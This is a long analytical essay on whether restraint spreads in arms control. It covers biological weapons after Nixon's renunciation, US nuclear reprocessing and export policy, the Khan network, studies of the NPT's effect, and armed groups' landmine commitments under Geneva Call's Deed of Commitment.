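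The renunciation also did not stop the sale of materials useful for biological weapons. In the 1980s Iraq bought some of its starting material from legitimate suppliers in the United States and France. Governments tightened the rules only afterwards. The Australia Group, a group of supplier countries formed in 1985 to control exports useful for chemical weapons, extended its controls to exports useful for biological weapons in the early 1990s.

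Iraq disbanded its biological weapons programme between 1992 and 1995 under compulsion from UN inspectors, who had gained the right to search the country after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Western intelligence agencies had missed much of the programme in the 1980s, and after the inspectors left in 1998, they came to believe wrongly that Iraq still had one.

That kind of error makes it hard to say whether biological weapons spread after 1972. American officials counted four countries with offensive programmes in 1972, ten in 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001. On those figures the convention looks like a failure. Leitenberg thinks it very possible that the true number had been roughly constant for 20 years, and several cases later dropped off the list:

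| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Closed its small programme by 1995 |
| Iraq | Disbanded its programme under inspection between 1992 and 1995 |
| Libya | American and British teams found in 2003 that it had never had an offensive programme |
| Cuba | Washington withdrew its accusation in 2004 |

Bain and Cirincione (2006) also found fewer state programmes than 15 years earlier, and knew of no state that had helped a terrorist group obtain biological weapons. North Korea is an exception to this decline. The CIA believed it had pursued biological weapons since the 1960s, before Nixon's decision, and had continued after joining the convention. In the 2020s, the State Department was still accusing North Korea and Russia of keeping offensive programmes.

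### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and spread biological agents, but apparently harmed nobody with them.

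Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with the cult's insiders to explain why its biological weapons program failed. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and that other obstacles would probably have defeated it if it had. The head of its biological work had pursued doctoral studies in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, stressed the need for "a hands-on feel" in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from CNAS, the think tank that published his study. The cult's equipment was crude, and it sprayed one of its products even though tests on mice had shown no toxic effect.

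Bleek found that norms had little influence on the cult's members and that repeated failure did not deter them. They turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 they killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Fear of investigation did constrain them somewhat, and they avoided legitimate suppliers in case the police traced a purchase after an attack. Yet the police missed a chance to catch them earlier. After neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

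Al-Qaeda made less progress. In 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, bought two computers in Kabul. ArtsJournal (2004) recounts from his article in The Atlantic that thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand documents. In a letter of 15 April 1999 to al-Qaeda's military commander, Zawahiri discussed chemical and biological weapons and admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he wrote, kept worrying aloud that such weapons were simple to make. The website 911plus reproduces the passage from a book by the journalist Peter Bergen.

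Zawahiri's letter is evidence that public warnings can give people ideas. He was presumably thinking of the 1990s, when American officials often described bioterrorism as easy. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to dramatise the threat. Nixon's renunciation was a different kind of message. He told the world that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, which gave others little reason to want them.

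Asahara reacted to American warnings in the opposite way. Bleek reports that Asahara, after his followers had failed several times, concluded that the Americans were exaggerating the danger to trick groups like his into wasting their efforts.

Al-Qaeda knew about the weapons but made little progress towards acquiring them. Leitenberg concludes that it had apparently neither obtained dangerous organisms nor begun laboratory work by the time American forces occupied Afghanistan. It was also short of money. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), which quotes Cullison's article, mentions a tiny proposed budget for the weapons programme and a message in which Zawahiri asks a subordinate to explain a $756 phone bill.

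A much better equipped attacker carried out the deadliest biological attack on Americans in this period, posting anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States in the autumn of 2001 and killing five people. Before the FBI named a culprit, Leitenberg warned that nobody could judge what the attack implied about terrorists until investigators had ruled out a link to the American biodefence programme. The FBI later blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and material from a state laboratory, which could keep working with such organisms after 1969 because its purpose was defence.

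### How much to credit to the renunciation

Most governments have never built biological weapons, and more than 180 have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's renunciation doesn't explain most of this, because many members had nothing to give up. The taboo is also older than his decision, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol shows.

Still, the behaviour of states that broke the norm suggests that it has some force. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid their programmes, and no government today openly defends having one. Hiding a weapon makes it less useful, because a state can't threaten an enemy with something it claims not to possess and has to keep the secret from many of its own officers and scientists.

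The renunciation's main effect was probably to help bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had drafted a ban before Nixon's announcement, but the United States could hardly have championed one while keeping its own stockpile, and the Soviet Union would have had a legitimate reason to refuse. The American example influenced other governments, but mainly those willing to negotiate.

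The Soviet record weakens the case for a supply effect. A large American programme in the 1970s and 1980s would have trained more specialists and produced more material for others to copy or steal, and the anthrax letters suggest how much damage one insider could do. But the enormous Soviet programme seems to have leaked very little, even when the Soviet state collapsed, and an American one might have leaked just as little. Leitenberg knew of only 10 to 12 researchers who had moved to Iran, mostly from institutes outside the weapons programme, and he knew of no transfer of dangerous organisms to another country.

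The renunciation had little effect on the most worrying actors. Inspectors ended Iraq's programme after the country's military defeat, South Africa's closed as apartheid was ending, and Aum Shinrikyo failed because the work was difficult and the cult did it badly. Historians have not found that the American decision slowed the Soviet programme.

The Soviet Union gained a huge lead in a kind of weapon that its rival had abandoned, but any advantage from this is hard to find. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that a much-discussed system for delivering the weapons by intercontinental missile was never finished or tested. Meanwhile, American nuclear weapons continued to deter attacks of any kind. The United States could tolerate a rival's cheating because it had given up a weapon it didn't need and kept another that served the same purpose. The same deception would have been much more dangerous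 to a country that had given up something it could not replace.

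## Nuclear technology: setting an example and refusing to sell

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is obtaining the material for its core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough. A country can get plutonium by reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium that formed inside it. It can get the uranium by enrichment, which raises the share of the kind of uranium that splits easily. Both processes can also supply fuel for power stations, so a country that buys a reprocessing or enrichment plant for civilian use may also gain the means to make material for a bomb.

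Countries that had this technology could therefore hold back by stopping their own use of it, hoping others would follow, or by refusing to sell it. The United States tried both in the 1970s, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was already in force. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites.

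### The American halt on reprocessing

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Five days before the 1976 election, President Gerald Ford put the start of a new American reprocessing plant on hold, according to PBS. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (Ford, 1976), he said that reprocessing should go ahead only if the world could effectively overcome the risk of spreading weapons, and he asked every country to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

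Carter went further after defeating Ford in the election. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), he put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal money for the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. He kept the ban on exporting the technology and offered other countries a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel so that they would have less reason to make their own. He hoped they would follow the American lead.

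The halt also suited Carter politically. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002) describes how he opposed reprocessing early in his campaign to win credibility with environmentalists, while assuring the nuclear industry that he did not oppose reactors. The halt cost the country little, since Carter had concluded that nuclear power could be economical without reprocessing. Foreign governments could see this, and a country with plenty of coal and uranium was not in a strong position to lecture countries that had neither.

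Ford had not expected the example to be enough. He said that no single nation, "not even the United States", could control the spread of reprocessing, and that American firms by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. A memo to him, published by the Office of the Historian, advised him to acknowledge in his statement that other countries would expand nuclear power whatever the United States did.

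France and Britain continued to reprocess used fuel. France enlarged its plant at La Hague, and Britain approved a big new one at Sellafield in 1978, after a public inquiry. Both sold the service to foreign customers, including Japan and West Germany. Japan opened a smaller plant at Tokai in 1977. It needed American permission because the fuel had come from the United States. Carter's officials agreed after some months of negotiation because they did not want a serious quarrel with an ally that imported nearly all its energy. Carter also arranged an international study of the alternatives, but it ended in 1980 without persuading the other nuclear countries to give up plutonium.

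The United States was not setting a very consistent example. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, a 1977 article, argued that the American agency deciding whether foreign customers could send American fuel for reprocessing had approved such transfers with too little regard for the risks. That spring, several environmental groups petitioned the agency to adopt proper rules.

President Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, as Clements (2024) recalls in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, but American companies did not resume commercial reprocessing. Clements, who campaigns against reprocessing, blames financial and technical obstacles. The main one was probably cheap uranium. The countries that ignored Carter did not gain much from doing so. Britain closed its Sellafield plant in 2018 for lack of customers. It was left with about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, which it decided in 2025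 to turn into a form suitable for burial.

### Where direct pressure worked

Several governments gave up plans for reprocessing in these years, but the dates make it hard to credit the American example. South Korea had agreed to buy a plant from France but cancelled the purchase in January 1976, nine months before Ford announced the American halt. In his statement, Ford said the United States had "firmly opposed" reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan, and he welcomed their decisions to forgo it. American officials had warned Seoul that if it went ahead, it could lose loans for reactors and damage the alliance that protected it from North Korea.

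Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop, but American officials found suspicious work the following year and made it close a laboratory. Its scientists resumed in secret. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior nuclear researcher left for the United States with evidence of it and Washington insisted that Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

In March 1976 Pakistan signed a contract to buy a French plant. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered Pakistan attack aircraft to cancel the deal and threatened it with a loss of aid if it didn't, but Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto refused. American pressure did persuade France, which stopped deliveries in 1978. By then Pakistan had begun to enrich uranium, so it had another route to a bomb.

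The best evidence for an example effect comes from the supplier countries. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no more contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany said the same in June 1977, although it kept an agreement to supply one to Brazil. Both announcements came after President Ford had asked for a freeze on exports and while the United States was refusing such sales itself. But the two governments were also under heavy American pressure, and they shared the American fear that more countries would get the bomb.

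Lanoszka (2018) finds in *Atomic Assurance* that American coercion did less to stop allies' nuclear programmes than most analysts assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States mattered more. Coercion and dependence are hard to separate in the case of South Korea, where the threat to withhold loans was frightening because the country needed them.

### Whether cutting an arsenal persuades anyone

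Giving up reprocessing was a minor sacrifice. Giving up nuclear weapons would set a more impressive example, and the United States has cut its arsenal by more than four-fifths since the 1960s. Matthew Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, studied the period from 1945 to 2011 and found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, helped others to do so, or voted for non-proliferation measures in the UN Security Council.

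This counts against a strong example effect, though it doesn't rule out a weak one. Very few states have acquired the bomb, so a weak effect could be hard to detect. The United States also kept enough weapons throughout to destroy any enemy, and a government that fears an attack has little reason to feel safer when its enemy goes from 20,000 warheads to 5,000. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) doubts that foreign leaders think about the American nuclear arsenal much at all. It also criticises Kroenig for leaving out where American troops are stationed, because foreign states are more likely to fear those troops than the arsenal.

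Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to help nonproliferation. In his summary for the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he writes that states without nuclear weapons look for policies which suggest that the nuclear powers intend to give the weapons up eventually, such as ratifying a ban on nuclear tests, rather than at the number of warheads. If he is right, Kroenig was wrong to measure disarmament by counting warheads.

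Knopf distinguishes a direct and an indirect way that the nuclear powers' arsenals might encourage proliferation. A nuclear power's weapons might lead another state to build its own, as Indian officials say China's did. Or the nuclear powers' failure to disarm might annoy other governments so much that they refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for another state to cheat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, made a similar reply to Kroenig, arguing that the treaty's legitimacy rests on a bargain in which the nuclear powers promised to disarm.

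The indirect link matters more for rogue states. Even if American restraint doesn't impress North Korea, it could still have an effect by persuading countries like Brazil or Indonesia to agree to inspections or sanctions. But Knopf expects the benefit to be modest. He also warns that cuts could backfire if they made allies doubt American protection and want their own bombs, though he thinks regular consultation with them can prevent this.

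### The suppliers' agreement

The Indian test also led the main nuclear suppliers to coordinate. At American suggestion, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met secretly in London in April 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the best-known supplier regime. Each had worried that if it refused a sale, a competitor would make it. President Ford complained that some suppliers were offering easier conditions than he thought prudent in order to win business.

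The group published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only if the buyer accepted inspections, and to exercise "restraint" in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws. They had serious gaps, because they left out industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as special steels and precision machine tools. The group added these in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much of this equipment Iraq had bought. The guidelines also did not bind countries outside the group, such as Pakistan, which has never joined, and China, which joined in 2004.

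Commercial competition explains only some sales. Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that states export the most sensitive technology for strategic reasons, usually to constrain an enemy, rather than because they are desperate for money. China, for example, helped Pakistan, which was also hostile to India. A supplier regime that removes the commercial incentive will not stop a government that wants the buyer to have a bomb.

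### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the suppliers' restrictions first as a buyer and then as a seller. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Khan translated technical documents and visited the enrichment plant. After the Indian test he wrote to Bhutto offering his help, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts.

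Pakistan then bought the parts separately. Few suppliers would have sold it a complete enrichment plant, but many sold it valves, pumps, steel tubes and power supplies, often without needing a licence. A British firm sold it electrical equipment that was supposedly for a textile mill. When governments tightened their rules, Khan's buyers used front companies, ordered through other countries, or bought the machine tools and materials to make the parts in Pakistan.

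China supplied what Khan had not been able to take from the Netherlands. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) reports that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig thinks Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, though other estimates are earlier. Pakistan tested several weapons in 1998.

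By the mid-1980s Khan had suppliers, spare parts and older machines that Pakistan no longer needed, and he began to sell. Members of his network met Iranian officials in Dubai in 1987 and offered them a list of designs and equipment. The network later added workshops in several countries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts to order, apparently without knowing what they were for, and a trading company in Dubai sent them on under false descriptions.

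| Customer | What it received | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge designs and samples from 1987, and parts for about 500 more machines in the 1990s | Copied the older design with difficulty, and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006 |
| Libya | Complete centrifuges and parts from 1997, uranium gas, and a Chinese bomb design | Installed a few machines, enriched nothing, and gave everything up |
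| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges and technical advice from the late 1990s | Tested a plutonium bomb in 2006, and showed American visitors a large enrichment plant in 2010 |

Kroenig adds that many suspect Pakistan also gave Iran and North Korea a bomb design, but that nobody has found firm evidence. He calls the transfers state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition" and says that heads of state and army chiefs supported them, but Pakistan has always blamed Khan alone.

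American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for several years before they moved against it. In October 2003 a cargo ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying containers of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory to Libya. Its German owner agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials removed the containers. Libya had already begun secret talks about its weapons, and in December it announced that it would give them up. It handed over its equipment and documents, which revealed who else had been buying and selling. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest and would not let foreign investigators question him. Courts in several countries later convicted a few of his associates.

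Swiss investigators found electronic copies of bomb plans on computers belonging to members of the network, and nobody can rule out that other copies exist.

Khan's network shows that a supplier regime can fail even when its members mostly keep their promises. Urenco did not choose to share its designs, and the firms that sold individual parts often broke no law. The regime still forced Khan to pay middlemen, accept delays and use false paperwork, and his customers had to trust him. Intelligence agencies could also recruit or follow each additional middleman.

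### How much foreign help matters

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig tried to measure how much foreign help contributes to getting nuclear weapons. He defined sensitive assistance as help designing a bomb, the supply of a significant quantity of bomb material, or help building a reprocessing or enrichment plant. His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year and 5,901 in total. For every country he recorded its wealth, industry, rivals, allies and form of government.

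He used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year. The model assigns each influence a coefficient, and the chance is multiplied by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that coefficient:

**multiplier = e^coefficient**

The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, so a country that had received such help was about eight times (e^2.093 ≈ 8.1) as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not. Having substantial heavy industry multiplied the chance by about 30. Kroenig concludes that what states can build explains more than what they want.

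The difficulty is that states that want a bomb are the ones that look for help. Kroenig dealt with this in two ways. He compared countries that had received help with otherwise similar countries that had not, and the multiplier rose to nearly 13. He also looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, and the multiplier fell to about 4.4. The smaller number is probably more useful here because all 18 countries had shown some interest in the bomb, although some wanted it more than others.

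All these results depend on very few cases. Nine countries got the bomb in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's findings held when he left out any one of those three, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when he left out two. Most of the twelve recipients he lists, including Japan, Brazil, Algeria and Libya, never got the bomb. Only North Korea has since joined the three that succeeded. His main example of a country that failed because nobody would help is Egypt, which the Soviet Union and China both turned down, though his own list includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980.

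*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) extended the argument to ordinary civilian help. It covered more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Physicists who learn to run a reactor can apply much of the same knowledge to a weapon, and a government that already employs them may find a weapons programme more tempting.

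Kroenig, by contrast, reports in a footnote that countries which had received foreign help to build a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. He suggests that some may have accepted reactors in return for giving up weapons, the exchange the treaty was meant to encourage. He and three other scholars also responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Fuhrmann counted every kind of civilian agreement, whereas Kroenig's check counted only help with a reactor. There is better evidence for withholding enrichment plants than for withholding all nuclear technology.

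In 2014 R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries. He argued that most had built working machines without foreign help, often with small teams and modest equipment. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had developed the simplest design as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. He rebuilt it at an American university in the late 1950s, and his reports were publicly available for a time. Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a determined state with ordinary engineering skills from building a bomb, and that governments should concentrate on why states want one.

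Kemp and Kroenig can both be partly right. Many countries could build a centrifuge, but foreign help can still save them years of trial and error. Kroenig points out that a centrifuge spins at roughly the speed of sound and that inexperienced engineers often lose control of it. Iraq spent ten years and billions of dollars trying one method of enrichment after another. But buying a design does not give a country the experience to use it. Iran needed nearly twenty years after the meeting in Dubai to enrich any uranium, and Libya, which had the same supplier and plenty of money, made almost no progress. Pakistan, which had Khan's own experience and Chinese engineers on site, did better.

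North Korea's history supports Kemp's argument. Its first bomb used plutonium, not uranium from Khan's centrifuges, and the plutonium came from a reactor that closely resembled a British design from the 1950s. Britain had published the details of that design, so no supplier regime in the 1980s could have withheld them.

Refusing to sell nuclear technology therefore seems to have a real but limited effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. It delays most states, and badly organised ones by decades, but may not delay a capable one by much. Buying from foreign suppliers also brings a risk of exposure, as Libya discovered, and a state that builds everything at home avoids that risk.

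### What the treaty can take credit for

The Washington Free Beacon essay counts five nuclear-armed states when the treaty took effect and four more since, and infers that the treaty failed. The count is slightly off because Israel, according to Kroenig, had assembled its first weapon by 1967, before anyone signed the treaty. But the essay also leaves out South Africa, which according to Scheinman (2021) is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up.

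| State | First weapon | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | By 1967 | Never joined |
| India | First test in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Pakistan | By about 1990 | Never joined |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 |

None of these states built its weapons while a member of the treaty in good standing. Supporters can argue that the treaty worked on the states that joined, and critics can reply that the dangerous ones stayed out. Which view is right depends on how many states would have the bomb without the treaty.

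President John Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. There are nine today. But Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the gap between his warning and the outcome doesn't measure the Nonproliferation Treaty's effect. Kroenig's figures give a more modest starting point. By 2000 at least 18 countries had run a weapons programme and nine had produced a weapon, so around nine had started without producing one. Other countries might have started if more of their neighbours had.

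The treaty was only partly responsible for these outcomes. Argentina and Brazil gave up their presumed programmes after their military governments fell, and joined the treaty several years later. American pressure stopped the programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and war and inspectors ended the rest of Iraq's programme ten years later.

Statistical studies of the treaty also face the selection problem, since many members may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen studies linked membership with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to correct for selection. They estimated each country's likelihood of joining from what was known about it, then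 compared members with similar non-members. They found that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

That is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so researchers cannot match countries on them. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The CSIS analysis accepts this but still doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

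The Free Beacon essay offers alliances as a better explanation, and some evidence supports this. In Kroenig's 2009 study, a defence pact with a nuclear power cut a country's chance of getting the bomb to about a sixth of what it would otherwise have been, though this result was only weakly significant. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in a collection of studies introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), also found that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. Japan and West Germany, both American allies, could have built one long ago but did not. South Korea began its programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops in 1971, which also fits the theory.

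Alliances don't explain everything. Even without an American guarantee, Sweden and Switzerland both considered building the bomb and decided against it. North Korea had defence treaties with both the Soviet Union and China, and built one anyway. The treaty and the alliances also worked together. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to restrain its own allies, and the treaty gave each a way to check on the other's allies. An American president who wanted to pressure Seoul could say he was upholding a rule and not just protecting a monopoly.

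Sanctions follow the same pattern. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions mainly deters states that depend on American trade and aid, and does so before they start a weapons program. The states that go ahead mostly have little to lose, so sanctions usually fail once imposed. This describes North Korea well, but it fits Pakistan much less well. Pakistan depended on American aid but regained it when the United States needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

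For states that joined and cheated, inspections mattered more than the promise. CSIS names Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea as members that pursued weapons in secret. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991, when it may have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA then began looking for hidden sites as well as checking declared ones, but it still largely missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. Of the five, only North Korea had tested a weapon by 2021, when CSIS published its analysis.

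North Korea never chose to stop, but it lost time. The Soviet Union made it join the treaty in 1985 in return for a promise of reactors. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent, and the dispute led to an agreement with the United States that froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002. Throughout the freeze, the plutonium already in its spent fuel stayed in a storage pond, monitored by inspectors who lived nearby. North Korea tested its first bomb twenty years after the reactor started up.

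## Landmines and the armed groups that gave them up

Since 1997, at least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Many were rebels whose governments called them criminals or terrorists, and no court could enforce their promises. These groups are the best evidence that restraint can spread to groups the law barely reaches.

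An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. It is cheap and can block a path without a sentry, but a child can set it off as easily as a soldier, and it may still work decades after the war ends.

### A treaty that only states can join

The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, the same month that six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, lost patience with disarmament talks in which any country could block a decision, and invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, also known as the Mine Ban Treaty. Members must immediately stop using, making and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

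Most of the countries that led the ban were middle-sized. The United States, Russia and China, which had the strongest armies, never joined it. The United States had wanted an exception for the mines defending South Korea, but the other governments refused.

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. The campaign counts as many as 40 that have stopped, including Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, even though these four have not joined the treaty. But in late 2024 the Biden administration twice announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, despite promising in 2022 not to export any.

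Rebels could not join the treaty banning landmines, because treaties of this kind are open only to states. Governments also tend to resist anything that might make an insurgent army look like a legitimate authority. Rebels laid many of the mines, so their exclusion left a large gap in the ban.

### The Deed of Commitment

Members of the landmine campaign founded Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, in 2000 to approach the armed groups directly. It offers them a substitute for the treaty, the Deed of Commitment. Under its text (Geneva Call, 2023), a group gives up using, making, acquiring, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines in all circumstances. It also agrees to destroy its stocks, help with clearance, admit inspectors to any area that may contain mines, and discipline fighters who disobey. Geneva Call may publicise violations, but it has no power to fine or arrest anyone.

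The ban covers any device that a person can set off by contact or proximity, including homemade bombs and some anti-vehicle mines. It doesn't cover a bomb that a fighter watches and detonates by remote control. A group that signs can therefore keep ambushing army convoys, which makes the promise easier to keep.

Signing the Deed doesn't change a group's legal status, but the ceremony obviously appeals to people who want the world to take them seriously. The group's leaders sign in the room in Geneva's City Hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the local government keeps the document. Geneva Call's *3rd Meeting of Signatories* (2023) describes how 70 representatives of 36 armed groups met in Geneva in November 2014 to review how they had carried out their promises.

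Of the 70 or more groups that have renounced mines, 48 did so by signing the Deed. Most of the others made their own declarations. One signatory, the Polisario Front, wants Western Sahara to be independent from Morocco. Western Sahara can't join the treaty because it has no official representation at the United Nations, and Morocco has chosen not to join. By January 2019 the Polisario had destroyed its entire stockpile of 20,493 mines, according to Geneva Call. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement, which was fighting the government in Khartoum, signed in 2001, two years before Sudan joined the treaty. Campaigners think the rebels' promise made it easier for the government to follow, because it no longer had to give up mines while its enemy kept them.

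### How well the groups have kept their word

When 34 groups had signed, Geneva Call reported that 29 had cooperated with its monitoring and that 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban among their fighters. Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017) quotes its legal adviser saying that signatories had "mainly respected their commitments". Bongard and Somer's *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (2011) also concludes that the Deed can improve compliance with at least some rules of war. But Bongard worked for Geneva Call, and much of the evidence comes from the organisation or the groups themselves.

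Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* says the organisation has never had to repudiate a Deed. This is limited evidence that groups comply, because Geneva Call first raises a suspected violation in private and would consider public exposure only if a group persistently refused to deal with serious violations. It also has a reason to be patient, since it needs the group's consent to keep visiting.

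As in research on treaties, selection is a severe problem here. Geneva Call lets a group sign only if orders reliably reach the group's fighters and Geneva Call staff can travel freely in its territory. It usually works with a group for a long time before either side is ready. By 2019 it had worked with more than 120 groups, and just over 60 had signed one or more of its Deeds, which also cover issues such as child soldiers and sexual violence. The signatories were therefore more disciplined and willing than other groups from the start, and some might have stopped laying mines without signing.

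Even so, armed groups did destroy stockpiles, and the treaty contributed to their promises. The Deed refers to the ban that states had already accepted, and Geneva Call would have had little to offer without that ban. The states' example influenced the groups, but someone had to visit them, explain the rule, and offer them a way to adopt it.

### Which groups commit

Tanisha Fazal and Margarita Konaev found in 2019 that armed groups fighting for a state of their own were more likely to sign the landmine Deed than groups with other aims. A separatist movement that wins its war can still fail if foreign governments refuse to recognise its state, so it has a reason to show early on that it would govern responsibly. A group trying to take over an existing state needs foreign approval less, because it would inherit that state's seat at the United Nations if it won.

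Hyeran Jo's book *Compliant Rebels* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the laws of war in general. Jo examined whether rebel groups killed civilians, recruited children, and let the Red Cross visit their prisoners. Groups that sought legitimacy from the local population, or from foreign supporters who cared about human rights, were more likely to obey the rules. A group that depends on villagers for food, recruits and information risks losing their support when its mines injure them.

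Both studies explain a group's compliance by what it wants, which can change with its situation. In 1998, when the Taliban governed most of Afghanistan, its leader Mullah Omar condemned landmines as un-Islamic and banned them. After losing power in 2001, the Taliban fought as insurgents and planted large numbers of homemade bombs that exploded when stepped on. In an October 2015 ceasefire, eight ethnic armed groups in Myanmar promised to stop planting mines. The army seized power in 2021, and the promise no longer seems to have any effect. In January 2025, the Karen National Liberation Army, whose political wing had signed the ceasefire, laid mines on a road, killing a Buddhist monk.

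A promise also binds only the people who stay. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) gave up mines as part of a peace process, but some of its fighters rejected the peace and carried on. The Colombian government's records, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines reproduces, attribute most recent mine incidents to these dissidents:

| Held responsible | Incidents in 2024 | January to July 2025 |
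|---|---|---|
| FARC dissidents | 708 | 529 |
| National Liberation Army, a left-wing guerrilla force | 164 | 157 |
| Criminal groups, including the Clan del Golfo drug gang | 10 | 8 |
| Other or unidentified armed groups | 48 | 60 |
| Nobody, for lack of evidence | 77 | 34 |

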